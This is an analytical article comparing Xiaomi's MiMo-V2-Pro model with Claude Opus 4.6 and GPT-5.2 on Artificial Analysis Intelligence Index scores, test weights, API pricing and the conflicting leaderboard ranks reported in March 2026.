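# MiMo-V2-Pro's benchmark rank and API price compared with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2

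## The model, its two rivals and the claims made in March 2026

MiMo-V2-Pro is a large language model released on 18 March 2026 by Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of smartphones and electric cars. It scored 49 on the Intelligence Index, according to *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, the independent AI testing company that runs the index. The index combines about ten tests into one number. The model drew notice mainly for what it seemed to offer at its price. The technology news site The Decoder reported in *Xiaomi launches three MiMo AI models to power agents, robots, and voice* that it nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model of the American company Anthropic, on coding and agent tasks. VentureBeat, another technology news site, put its price at around a seventh or a sixth of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged.

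### Xiaomi's MiMo team

Xiaomi came late to language models. Its first, MiMo, dates from April 2025, according to Ngo's *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi* (2025). That November, the researcher Luo Fuli confirmed on X that she would head the MiMo team. Luo had studied electronics and computer science at Peking University, according to the university's profile of her, *How Luo Fuli Keeps an Earthy Touch* (2026). She then worked at DeepSeek, the Chinese startup whose low-cost models set off a worldwide sell-off of technology shares in 2025. The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources its self developed AI large model* lists her among the core developers of the earlier DeepSeek-V2 model.

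The team released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 with open weights, so anyone could download its parameters and run it. Three months later, the team launched three models at once: MiMo-V2-Pro for text, MiMo-V2-Omni, which also handles images, video and audio, and a speech synthesizer. Luo called the launch "a quiet ambush" and attributed the surprise to how fast the field had moved from chatbots to agents.

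An agent here is a model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a terminal or a browser. The model chooses each action, and separate software, called the agent framework, runs it and returns the result to the model. Xiaomi was thinking mainly of OpenClaw, an open-source framework that spread quickly in China in early 2026. It presented MiMo-V2-Pro as the "brain" of agent systems and trained it on a range of agent frameworks, so one would expect the model to do best on agent tasks.

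### What Xiaomi released

MiMo-V2-Pro has more than one trillion parameters, the adjustable values that determine how a model processes text, but it uses only 42 billion of them for any one token (a short piece of text, often part of a word). It does this through a design called a "mixture of experts". According to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), most layers of its predecessor, MiMo-V2-Flash, contain 256 small networks, the experts, and the model picks eight of them for each token, so it uses only 15 billion of its 309 billion parameters at a time. Both figures are roughly three times as large for MiMo-V2-Pro.

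The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token takes, so a very large model of this kind can be fairly cheap to run. This probably helps explain the low price, but it is unclear how much, because Xiaomi's launch texts give no running costs and a company entering a market may also accept a thin margin or a loss.

Text length also affects how much computation a model needs. A language model uses an operation called attention to relate each token to the ones before it, and if every layer attends to the whole text, the work grows with the square of the text's length. MiMo-V2-Flash avoids most of this work by following every five layers that attend only to a window of 128 tokens with one that attends to everything. Xiaomi says this reduces the work on long texts nearly sixfold. MiMo-V2-Pro uses seven windowed layers for each global one. The global layers still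 cover the whole text, and the model doesn't set any of it aside as less relevant, so VentureBeat's explanation that the model skims 85% of the data and concentrates on the most relevant 15% is misleading.

The model also has a small add-on that drafts several tokens ahead for the main model to check in parallel. In MiMo-V2-Flash, a three-layer version of this add-on made text generation up to 2.6 times faster.

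In March 2026, Xiaomi sold a narrower product than Anthropic or OpenAI did. MiMo-V2-Pro reads and writes only text, with no support for images. Its context window, the most text it can take in at once, is one million tokens, though Xiaomi charged double rates for requests above 256,000. Xiaomi did not release the weights and sold the model only through its own API, the paid interface through which software sends text to a model and receives its answers. For the first week, developers could also use it free through five partner tools, including OpenClaw. Luo promised an open variant for "when the models are stable enough to deserve it", and Xiaomi later released the weights of the successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, as The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks* reported.

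*MiMo-V2-Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, Artificial Analysis' standing page on the model, now lists it as deprecated and proprietary, with no public API, and recommends its successor. Without weights or an API, outsiders cannot rerun the March tests to check the figures.

### Tokens, bills and reasoning effort

Xiaomi, Anthropic and OpenAI each publish list prices per million tokens, with a higher rate for output (the text the model returns) than for input (the text a customer sends). All three charge less for prompt caching, the reuse of text the model has already processed. Agents benefit from this a good deal, since an agent typically resends the growing record of its work at every step.

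The cost of using a model depends on how much text it produces as well as its list price, so two models with the same list price can cost very different amounts to use. All three models here can reason before they answer, and the text they write while reasoning counts as output. When Artificial Analysis ran MiMo-V2-Pro through the index, the model produced 77 million output tokens, about 70 million of which were reasoning.

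Customers can partly control this with a reasoning effort setting. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 four levels, from "low" to "max", with "high" as the default, and advised developers to turn it down to "medium" if the model overthinks a task. OpenAI added an "xhigh" level for GPT-5.2, above the four existing levels. Artificial Analysis compared MiMo-V2-Pro's cost with those of Claude Opus 4.6 at "max" and GPT-5.2 at "xhigh", the highest setting for each. A developer who leaves Claude Opus 4.6 on its default setting probably pays less than that comparison implies, and perhaps gets slightly weaker answers.

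### Hunter Alpha, 11 to 18 March

On 11 March, a week before the launch, a free model called Hunter Alpha, with no stated developer, appeared on OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers query dozens of models through one interface. Many users took it for DeepSeek's awaited V4. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*, a Reuters report, explains why the guess was reasonable. The model's profile page advertised a trillion parameters and a million-token context window, which matched what Chinese media expected of V4. When Reuters tested the chatbot, it gave its knowledge cutoff as May 2025, the same date DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. Such anonymous trials are fairly common. In February, another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, had tested part of its GLM-5 system on OpenRouter as "Pony Alpha".

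On 18 March Xiaomi identified Hunter Alpha as "an early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro". It said that a further week of work had significantly improved the model's handling of long texts and its stability in agent tasks. People's impressions of Hunter Alpha are therefore of an unfinished version, not the model Xiaomi went on to sell. The finished model was presumably better, but Xiaomi's announcement includes no before-and-after figures to show by how much.

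Xiaomi still cited that week as evidence for the model. In its launch text, it says users reported that the model beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-priced model, in most scenarios, though it labels this as early testing and "not the final performance". Xiaomi also says that Hunter Alpha processed more than one trillion tokens and topped OpenRouter's daily chart on several days, and that coding tools sent the most traffic, which it took as confirmation that the model was reliable in real development work. The traffic is weak evidence of that, because Hunter Alpha was free and people thought it might be China's most anticipated model. Either would bring in heavy use whether or not the code it wrote was any good. One engineer told Reuters that the model stood out for its long context together with reasoning "and free access".

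Artificial Analysis published its write-up on 20 March, two days after the launch. It had probably tested the model before the launch, since Xiaomi quoted a rank from the index in its launch text.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Opus 4.6 with 1 million-token context support* (2026). *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that it took first place on the Intelligence Index at launch. It was also the first Opus model with a million-token context window, then in beta. It was still Anthropic's flagship when Xiaomi chose it for comparison six weeks later, so the comparison was a demanding one. Dubach (2026) notes that Anthropic now sells it as a legacy model and lists 5 February 2027 as its earliest retirement date.

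GPT-5.2 was an easier target because it was no longer OpenAI's latest model when Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2-Pro. OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025, and *Introducing GPT-5.2* (OpenAI, 2025) describes three versions, Instant, Thinking and Pro. The comparisons with MiMo-V2-Pro use the Thinking version, which is called "GPT-5.2" in the API. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, thirteen days before Xiaomi's launch (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*). GPT-5.4 immediately replaced GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT, and its list price in the API was slightly higher.

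The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 varies by task, according to scores published by OpenAI. The two are close on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair, with 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 55.6% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 leads by 75.1% to 62.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal, and by 75.0% to 47.3% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests operating a desktop computer. The gap is therefore widest on agent tasks, the kind of work Xiaomi advertised MiMo-V2-Pro for, and a lead over GPT-5.2 on those tasks is no evidence of a lead over the best model OpenAI was selling that month.

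Xiaomi may have prepared its charts before GPT-5.4 came out. The charts also show Google's Gemini 3 Pro, although Artificial Analysis was already listing Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview two days after the launch. Artificial Analysis included GPT-5.4 in one of its agent comparisons but, like Xiaomi, used GPT-5.2 when it compared the cost of running the index.

### The claims

Xiaomi said that MiMo-V2-Pro came close to Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder repeated this in stronger terms. The claim that it cost a sixth or a seventh as much came from VentureBeat, which applied the figure to OpenAI and Anthropic together and only to requests under 256,000 tokens.

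Xiaomi's claims were inconsistent. In a second launch text, on its developer platform, Xiaomi wrote that in hands-on use the model had surpassed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was approaching Opus 4.6, at one-fifth of their price. Later in the same text, when discussing benchmarks, it placed the model in one tier with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, an older and weaker group. The page's update date is 28 May 2026, so its wording in March may have differed. The Decoder's article also hedged, opening with near-parity on coding and agent tasks but concluding that MiMo-V2-Pro "still has work to do" on general agent tasks.

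| Subject | Claim about MiMo-V2-Pro | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 49 on the Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis |
| Rank | Tenth on the index | Artificial Analysis; repeated by VentureBeat |
| | Eighth worldwide, second in China | Xiaomi; repeated by VentureBeat |
| | Seventh worldwide | The Decoder |
| Agent results | Approaching Claude Opus 4.6 | Xiaomi |
| | Nearly matching Claude Opus 4.6 | The Decoder |
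| Coding results | Better than Claude Sonnet 4.6; close to Claude Opus 4.6 in the experience of Xiaomi's own engineers | Xiaomi |
| | Nearly matching Claude Opus 4.6 | The Decoder |
| Price | One-fifth of the price of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Xiaomi |
| | Around a seventh or a sixth of the cost of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | VentureBeat |

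## The score of 49 and how it was calculated

The 49 is a weighted average of MiMo-V2-Pro's results on ten tests, rounded from 49.2. On the same index, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53 at "max" effort and GPT-5.2 scored 51 at "xhigh". Claude Opus 4.6 led Xiaomi's model by about four points overall and by more on the agent, coding and science tests. MiMo-V2-Pro narrowed the overall gap by following precise instructions better and by declining to answer many questions it might have got wrong.

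### The tests in version 4.0

Artificial Analysis revises the index every few months, and scores from different versions are not comparable. When version 4.0 came out in January 2026, the top score dropped from 73 to 50 because the tests had become harder, The Decoder reported. The 49 is a version 4.0 score, because that version was in use on 18 March, the day of Xiaomi's launch. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* dates version 4.0 from January to June 2026, and a page the company had online on launch day also names version 4.0 and lists its ten tests.

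Version 4.0 dropped three tests that the best models had nearly mastered. One was AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems on which GPT-5.2 had scored almost 97%, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The replacements, GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt, left models more room to improve. The new version sorts its tests into four categories, each worth a quarter of the score.

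| Category | Test | What a model has to do | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Produce documents, spreadsheets, slides and similar work for tasks from 44 occupations | 220 tasks |
| | τ²-Bench Telecom | Help a simulated customer with a phone or mobile data problem | 114 tasks, three attempts each |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Finish programming and system administration jobs in a command-line terminal | 44 tasks, three attempts each |
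| | SciCode | Write Python code for scientific computing problems | Scored by sub-problem |
| General | AA-LCR | Answer questions that require reasoning across about 100,000 tokens of documents | 100 questions |
| | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts from 42 topics, or decline to answer | 6,000 questions |
| | IFBench | Follow precise instructions, for example on counting or formatting | 294 questions, five attempts each |
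| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions from many disciplines | 2,158 questions |
| | GPQA Diamond | Answer four-option, graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 198 questions |
| | CritPt | Solve unpublished, research-level physics problems | 70 problems, five attempts each |

All models get the same English prompts, without worked examples. Where a test allows several attempts, Artificial Analysis averages the results, so a model that succeeds once in three tries gets a third of the credit.

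Unlike an exam, the agent and terminal tests check whether the model completed a task. In Terminal-Bench Hard, the model has up to 100 rounds of terminal commands to do jobs such as modernizing a COBOL program, recovering a password or installing Windows XP. An attempt counts only if it passes all of the job's automatic checks. In τ²-Bench Telecom, a second language model plays a customer, who can also change settings on the phone. The outcome depends on whether, for example, the phone's data connection works at the end, regardless of how polite the conversation was.

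In GDPval-AA, which has no answer key, a language model judge compares two models' work on the same task without knowing which model produced which. Artificial Analysis converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings. The bigger the gap between two models' ratings, the more often the higher-rated model is expected to win.

### AA-Omniscience and the 30% hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience tests models on questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its headline score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Declining to answer counts as zero, and a model that gives more wrong answers than right ones scores below zero.

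MiMo-V2-Pro scored +5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored +14, according to Artificial Analysis. A score of +5 was respectable at the time. Only five models had positive scores when version 4.0 came out in January, and MiMo-V2-Pro was ahead of its Chinese competitors GLM-5 (+2), Kimi K2.5 (−8) and Qwen3.5 397B (−30). It was far behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (+33).

Artificial Analysis attributed the result mainly to a low hallucination rate of 30%, down from 48% for MiMo-V2-Flash. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* defines this rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, but the published figures contradict that definition. Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Claude Opus 4.6, had an accuracy of 43% and a hallucination rate of 58%, so its right and wrong answers would add up to more than 100%.

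The figures are consistent if the rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, instead of declining, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 58% of the other 57%, or 33% of all questions. Subtracting 33 from 43 gives 10, the score VentureBeat reported.

The same arithmetic gives MiMo-V2-Pro's accuracy, which Artificial Analysis's write-up leaves out. If *a* is the percentage of questions it answered correctly, then *a* − 0.30 × (100 − *a*) = 5, so *a* is about 27. Artificial Analysis's *Opus 4.6* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's hallucination rate two points above Claude Opus 4.5's, which makes it about 60%. With a score of +14, that implies an accuracy of about 46%.

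| Out of 100 questions (inferred) | MiMo-V2-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27 | 46 |
| Wrong | 22 | 32 |
| Declined | 51 | 22 |

MiMo-V2-Pro gave fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 4.6 because it declined about half of the questions. When it did answer, it was right about 55% of the time, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 4.6. Its low hallucination rate is therefore a poor measure of how much the model knows. Declining is useful to customers for whom a wrong answer is worse than none, but those who need the fact will get it much less often from MiMo-V2-Pro than from Claude Opus 4.6.

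### From ten results to one score

Artificial Analysis no longer shows scores on its standing page for MiMo-V2-Pro. However, Design for Online's *Xiaomi* (2026), a page on a site that compares AI models, lists seven of the ten results and credits them to Artificial Analysis:

- GPQA Diamond: 87%
- Humanity's Last Exam: 28.3%
- SciCode: 42.5%
- Terminal-Bench Hard: 40.9%
- IFBench: 68.8%
- AA-LCR: 60.7%
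- τ²-Bench Telecom: 95%

A second copy of the Artificial Analysis data, dated 26 March 2026, has the same results and index score of 49.2. Artificial Analysis's write-up gives the GDPval-AA rating and the AA-Omniscience result, so only the CritPt result is missing.

The version history lists a weight of 25% for each category, and VentureBeat reported weights of 6.25% each for AA-Omniscience's accuracy and hallucination rate. The index therefore counts these two measures separately and doesn't use the +5.

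The weights within the coding category can be worked out from the models' coding scores. Design for Online lists a coding score of 41.4 for MiMo-V2-Pro, which matches an average that counts Terminal-Bench Hard twice and SciCode once: (2 × 40.9 + 42.5) ÷ 3 = 41.4. The same formula works for Claude Opus 4.6, whose coding score is 48.1 in Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)* (2026). Terminal-Bench Hard therefore made up about 16.7% of the whole index and SciCode about 8.3%.

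The other weights used here are inferences:

- **Scientific reasoning:** Humanity's Last Exam counts twice as much as GPQA Diamond or CritPt. Artificial Analysis (2026) published this ratio for the next version, 4.1.
- **General:** AA-LCR and IFBench share equally what AA-Omniscience leaves over, so they get 6.25% each.
- **Agents:** GDPval-AA counts twice as much as τ²-Bench Telecom, the same ratio as in coding.
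- **Elo conversion:** GDPval-AA's rating has to become a number between 0 and 100 before it can enter an average. Artificial Analysis now converts the rating from another of its tests by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Applied to GDPval-AA, that formula turns MiMo-V2-Pro's 1426 into 46.3%.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the better check on these assumptions because its results on all ten tests are available or can be calculated from published figures. The calculation gives 53.0. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) gives Opus 4.6's score as 53, and the benchmark-tracking page *Claude Opus 4.6 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)* gives it as 52.9.

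The calculation gives MiMo-V2-Pro 49.1 before CritPt is added. The reported score is 49.2, which is consistent with a CritPt score between zero and about 3%. Such a low score is plausible because the best CritPt result in January was under 12% and several models solved no problems.

Other weights fit much worse. If the tests within the agents, coding and science categories all counted equally, MiMo-V2-Pro would have scored about 52 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 55. The inferred weights are therefore probably right or very close, though some other combination could also match both totals.

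Design for Online also lists an "Agentic Index" of 68 for MiMo-V2-Pro, which is easy to mistake for the model's score in the agents category. The index equals the plain average of the τ²-Bench Telecom and Terminal-Bench Hard scores and leaves out GDPval-AA. Using the weights above, the model scored about 62.5 in the agents category.

### Where Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead

The table below uses the weights to break down the gap between the two models by test. A positive number in the last column means the test added to Claude Opus 4.6's lead, and a negative number means it reduced that lead.

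| Test | Weight | MiMo-V2-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | Effect on the gap, in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA, converted from Elo | 16.7% | 46.3% | 55.3% | +1.5 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 8.3% | 95% | 92.1% | −0.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 16.7% | 40.9% | 46.2% | +0.9 |
| SciCode | 8.3% | 42.5% | 51.9% | +0.8 |
| AA-LCR | 6.25% | 60.7% | 70.7% | +0.6 |
| IFBench | 6.25% | 68.8% | 53.1% | −1.0 |
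| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 6.25% | about 27% | about 46% | +1.2 |
| AA-Omniscience, 100% minus hallucination rate | 6.25% | 70% | about 40% | −1.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.5% | 28.3% | 36.7% | +1.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6.25% | 87% | 89.6% | +0.2 |
| CritPt | 6.25% | about 1% (inferred) | 13% | +0.7 |
| **Index score as reported** | | **49.2** | **52.9** | **+3.7** |

The effects add up to slightly more than 3.7 because of rounding and the inferred figures. Claude Opus 4.6 led on most of the tests, and those leads alone would have put it about seven points ahead. MiMo-V2-Pro's better results, nearly all on IFBench and the hallucination rate, narrowed the gap by roughly three points.

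Both of these are in the general category, where MiMo-V2-Pro led by about 57 to 53. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 53.2 across the other three categories, 6.5 points more than MiMo-V2-Pro's 46.7. A developer choosing a model for coding or agent work could therefore reasonably have expected a bigger difference than the gap between the headline scores.

The hallucination component of version 4.0 is somewhat suspect because it rewarded caution so heavily. A model that declined every question would have had an accuracy of zero and a hallucination rate of zero, which would have earned it 6.25 index points from AA-Omniscience. MiMo-V2-Pro earned about 6.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 5.4, even though MiMo-V2-Pro's headline result on the test was nine points lower. In June, Artificial Analysis changed the weights so that accuracy counted twice as much as avoiding hallucinations.

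MiMo-V2-Pro has a clearer lead on IFBench, at almost 16 percentage points, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 did poorly there, scoring about five points below Claude Opus 4.5. IFBench tests whether a model can meet exact, checkable requirements in a single reply. That matters for software that needs output in a fixed format, but it is a weak measure of performance on long tasks. Artificial Analysis dropped the test from the index in June.

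Some other published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 don't belong in this comparison. Dataconomy's list mixes in results from elsewhere, including 53.1% on Humanity's Last Exam and 99.3% on τ²-Bench Telecom, compared with 36.7% and 92.1% respectively in the Artificial Analysis data. Differences that large probably come from the test setup, such as whether the model could use tools. The index avoids this problem because Artificial Analysis runs every model itself under the same conditions.

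MiMo-V2-Pro's uneven profile is somewhat unusual, because models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, taken after the index had moved to version 4.1. Among the 96 model configurations with results on all twelve tests in the study, the average correlation between two tests was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the models identically.

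To check whether a single measure of general ability captures everything the tests have in common, Zhu then hid one test at a time and predicted its scores from the others. Several underlying measures predicted the hidden scores slightly better than one did with the linear statistical methods that fitted best, but worse with methods that use decision trees. This supports using the index as a rough guide to a model's ability, though for two models only four points apart, the results on individual tests are worth checking as well.

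### The gap to GPT-5.2

There is less data on GPT-5.2. It scored 51 on the index, and its CritPt result of 11.6% was the best in January. If MiMo-V2-Pro scored around 1% on CritPt, that test accounts for about 0.6 points of the two-point gap between MiMo-V2-Pro and GPT-5.2.

Terminal-Bench Hard may account for another point. MEO Advisors' *Terminal-Bench Hard* (2026), a ranking that uses Artificial Analysis data, lists "GPT-5.2 Chat" at 47.0%, about six percentage points above MiMo-V2-Pro. The label leaves the version and effort setting unclear. The score is more likely to belong to the reasoning version than to GPT-5.2 Instant, because it would be surprising for a model built for quick replies to outscore Claude Opus 4.6 at "max" effort.

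On GDPval-AA, the two models had almost the same rating, with GPT-5.2 at 1428 in January and MiMo-V2-Pro at 1426 in March. Judging by these figures, GPT-5.2's lead came mostly from terminal work and research-level physics.

### What a one-point gap means

Several models scored within two points of MiMo-V2-Pro's 49 on the index. GLM-5, from Zhipu AI, scored 50. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex, a coding version of GPT-5.2, also scored 49. Grok 4.20 Beta, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored 48, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 47.

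Artificial Analysis estimates that the index has a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%, VentureBeat reported. If Artificial Analysis tested the same model repeatedly, the score would nearly always fall within that distance of the average. The estimate comes from running certain models more than ten times. The "1%" could mean one index point or 1% of the score, which would be about half a point for MiMo-V2-Pro.

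A comparison between two models involves the error in both scores. If each score could be off by a full point, the difference between them could be off by about 1.4 points (the square root of two), assuming the errors are independent. On that cautious reading:

- **GLM-5 and Grok 4.20 Beta:** The one-point gaps are too small to show which model is better.
- **GPT-5.2:** The gap of about two points is probably real, but rounding makes it uncertain. A score of 51 can stand for anything from 50.5 to 51.5, so the true gap to 49.2 could be as small as 1.3.
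- **Kimi K2.5:** By the same reasoning, MiMo-V2-Pro was ahead by at least 1.7 points, which is just outside the margin.
- **Claude Opus 4.6:** A gap of 3.7 points is well beyond what repeated testing would produce by chance.
- **MiMo-V2-Flash:** Xiaomi's earlier model scored 41, so the eight-point improvement is beyond doubt.

A one-point difference in index score can depend on very few tasks. On Terminal-Bench Hard, each model makes 132 attempts, and MiMo-V2-Pro succeeded in 54 (40.9%). Eight more successes would have raised its index score by a full point, level with GLM-5. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 61, seven more than MiMo-V2-Pro. It scored about three percentage points higher with its reasoning switched off than at "max" effort.

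Artificial Analysis's stated margin of ±1 also covers only the variation between repeated runs of the same questions. A different set of questions could change the scores by more. If the 44 terminal tasks are a random sample of all terminal work, MiMo-V2-Pro's result on that test could be off by as much as 15 percentage points, or about 2.4 index points. The uncertainty in a comparison is smaller, because all models face the same tasks and a hard selection lowers all their scores. But the uncertainty about how two models would compare on a customer's own work is still greater than ±1.

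Even the reproduced score can change over time. GPT-5.2 had 50 points when version 4.0 of the index came out and 51 soon afterwards, although neither the model nor the version number had changed. While version 4.0 was in use, Artificial Analysis adjusted the GDPval-AA ratings used in the index and replaced the language models that grade GDPval-AA and AA-Omniscience. Any of these changes could have raised the score, or a small shift could have been enough to round it up to 51.

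MiMo-V2-Pro scored four points below Claude Opus 4.6, about the same as the gap between successive Anthropic flagship models that year. Claude Opus 4.5 had 49 points in January, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 53 in February and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 57 in April. MiMo-V2-Pro was therefore level on this index with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, four months before Xiaomi's launch.

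## Tenth, eighth or seventh: why the reported ranks differ

MiMo-V2-Pro ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index according to Artificial Analysis, eighth according to Xiaomi, and seventh according to The Decoder, probably because they counted different models. Nine entries ranked above MiMo-V2-Pro. Xiaomi may have left out two older ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex, which would put MiMo-V2-Pro eighth, but it never explained its count.

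### Where each rank came from

Artificial Analysis ranked MiMo-V2-Pro tenth in its 20 March write-up, just behind GPT-5.2 Codex and just ahead of Grok 4.20 Beta.

Xiaomi had claimed eighth place two days earlier. Its launch page and developer release note both say, citing Artificial Analysis, that the model ranked eighth worldwide and second among Chinese models. Xiaomi repeated the claim to investors on 24 March in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*, which ranked the model "8th by model" and "5th by brand". A footnote correctly dates both ranks to 18 March. Artificial Analysis had published the tenth-place rank before Xiaomi filed the announcement, so investors got the older and better figure.

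Chinese news reports got the eighth-place ranking from Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder and chief executive, who presented the model in Beijing on 19 March. 心月 (2026), in the Huanqiu article *小米发布新一代SU7 三年拟投600亿深耕AI领域*, reports the ranking from that event without naming Artificial Analysis. A Chinese-language repost attributes a longer statement to Lei, that MiMo-V2-Pro was eighth among models, fifth by company and ahead of xAI's Grok. Xiaomi's filing supports both rankings, and Artificial Analysis's scores support the comparison with Grok. All these reports rely on Xiaomi, so they are not independent evidence that the model ranked eighth.

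A single VentureBeat article credited the model's tenth place to Artificial Analysis, then closed by ranking it second in China and eighth worldwide "on established intelligence indices". The tenth and eighth places come from the same ranking, although the plural "indices" makes them look like they come from different ones.

The Decoder ranked the model seventh worldwide, with two Chinese models, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.7, ahead of it. That would make it third in China, so The Decoder gave it a higher world rank than Xiaomi did but a lower one among Chinese models.

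### The top of the leaderboard in March 2026

Artificial Analysis's write-up names the models ranked next to MiMo-V2-Pro, and other version 4.0 scores show most of the models ranked above them. The score for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview comes from LMLearning's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a Chinese site's copy of the ranking from 31 May. GPT-5.4 scored almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

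| Model | Company | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | about 57 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | above 49 (inferred) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | Anthropic | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max) | Anthropic | above 49 (inferred) |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | OpenAI | 51 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 49 in January; place inferred |
| GPT-5.2 Codex (xhigh) | OpenAI | 49 |
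| **MiMo-V2-Pro** | **Xiaomi** | **49** |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | xAI | 48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 47 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Alibaba | 45 |

A model in tenth place has nine entries above it. Six of them are fairly certain from the scores, and the other three are inferences:

- **Claude Sonnet 4.6** had a rating of 1633 on GDPval-AA, the test of office work, compared with 1426 for MiMo-V2-Pro. With the weights worked out in the previous section, that difference alone is worth about 1.7 index points.
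- **GPT-5.3 Codex** was OpenAI's replacement for GPT-5.2 Codex, which was itself just ahead of MiMo-V2-Pro. It would be surprising if the newer model had scored lower.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** is the least certain. It had 49 points in January, so it was roughly level with MiMo-V2-Pro and could have been on either side. GPT-5.2's score had crept up by a point since the launch of version 4.0, and a much smaller rise would have been enough to put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead.

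In this reconstruction, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fourth and GPT-5.2 sixth. Each would be a place or two higher if GPT-5.3 Codex or Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower than the values assumed in the table. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first when it came out in February, so it had already fallen several places by the time Xiaomi chose it for comparison.

### How tenth could become eighth

MiMo-V2-Pro ranks eighth if Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex are excluded. One reason to exclude them is that Anthropic and OpenAI had already released their successors. Xiaomi's launch page shows a chart of the index next to its claim. If the chart showed only a selection of models, Xiaomi may have counted only those.

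GPT-5.2 also had a successor, GPT-5.4, so strictly counting only the newest model in each line would remove GPT-5.2 as well and put MiMo-V2-Pro seventh. But the list Xiaomi used for its claim does seem to have included GPT-5.2. Вакуленчик's *Xiaomi Unveils Flagship AI Model MiMo V2 Pro* places the model eighth and names GPT-5.2 among those ahead of it.

The 31 May copy of the ranking is inconsistent in the same way. Its top ten omits GPT-5.4 but still includes Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 57 points, although the two models were almost level in March. Yet it includes both Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8. Published versions of the ranking therefore seem to drop some replaced models and keep others, which makes it more believable that Xiaomi's list kept GPT-5.2 but not the other two.

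Ties could also explain the difference. MiMo-V2-Pro and GPT-5.2 Codex both had 49 points, and Artificial Analysis put GPT-5.2 Codex ahead, presumably because its unrounded score was higher. Many rankings would give both models the same place. If Claude Opus 4.5 still had 49 points in March, three models were tied with seven above them, and all three could be called joint eighth. If Claude Opus 4.5 had risen to 50, MiMo-V2-Pro would be joint ninth, and ties would not explain the eighth-place rank. The available scores don't show which score Claude Opus 4.5 had in March.

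The difference in dates is a less likely explanation. Xiaomi's rank is from 18 March and Artificial Analysis's write-up is from 20 March, so two models would have had to enter the list above MiMo-V2-Pro in two days. MiniMax-M2.7, released on 18 March, could be one of them, but Artificial Analysis did not mention it when comparing MiMo-V2-Pro with other Chinese models on 20 March. The VentureBeat article that gave the tenth place also said Xiaomi had released the model "today", so unless VentureBeat updated the article later, both ranks were reported almost as soon as the model came out.

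A model's rank can also change because the leaderboard can list the same model at several reasoning effort settings. In the 31 May ranking, GPT-5.5 took three of the first six places, at "xhigh", "high" and "medium", and Gemini 3.5 Flash appeared twice. Kimi K2.6 was tenth, but it would have been seventh if each model were counted once, and fifth if each company were counted once.

Xiaomi's phrase "8th by model" would fit a count that ignored extra settings of the same model. But this would explain the gap in March only if two of the nine entries above MiMo-V2-Pro were second settings of models already on the list. The reconstruction has nine different models in those places, so the explanation fails unless one of the inferred entries is wrong.

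### The Decoder's seventh place

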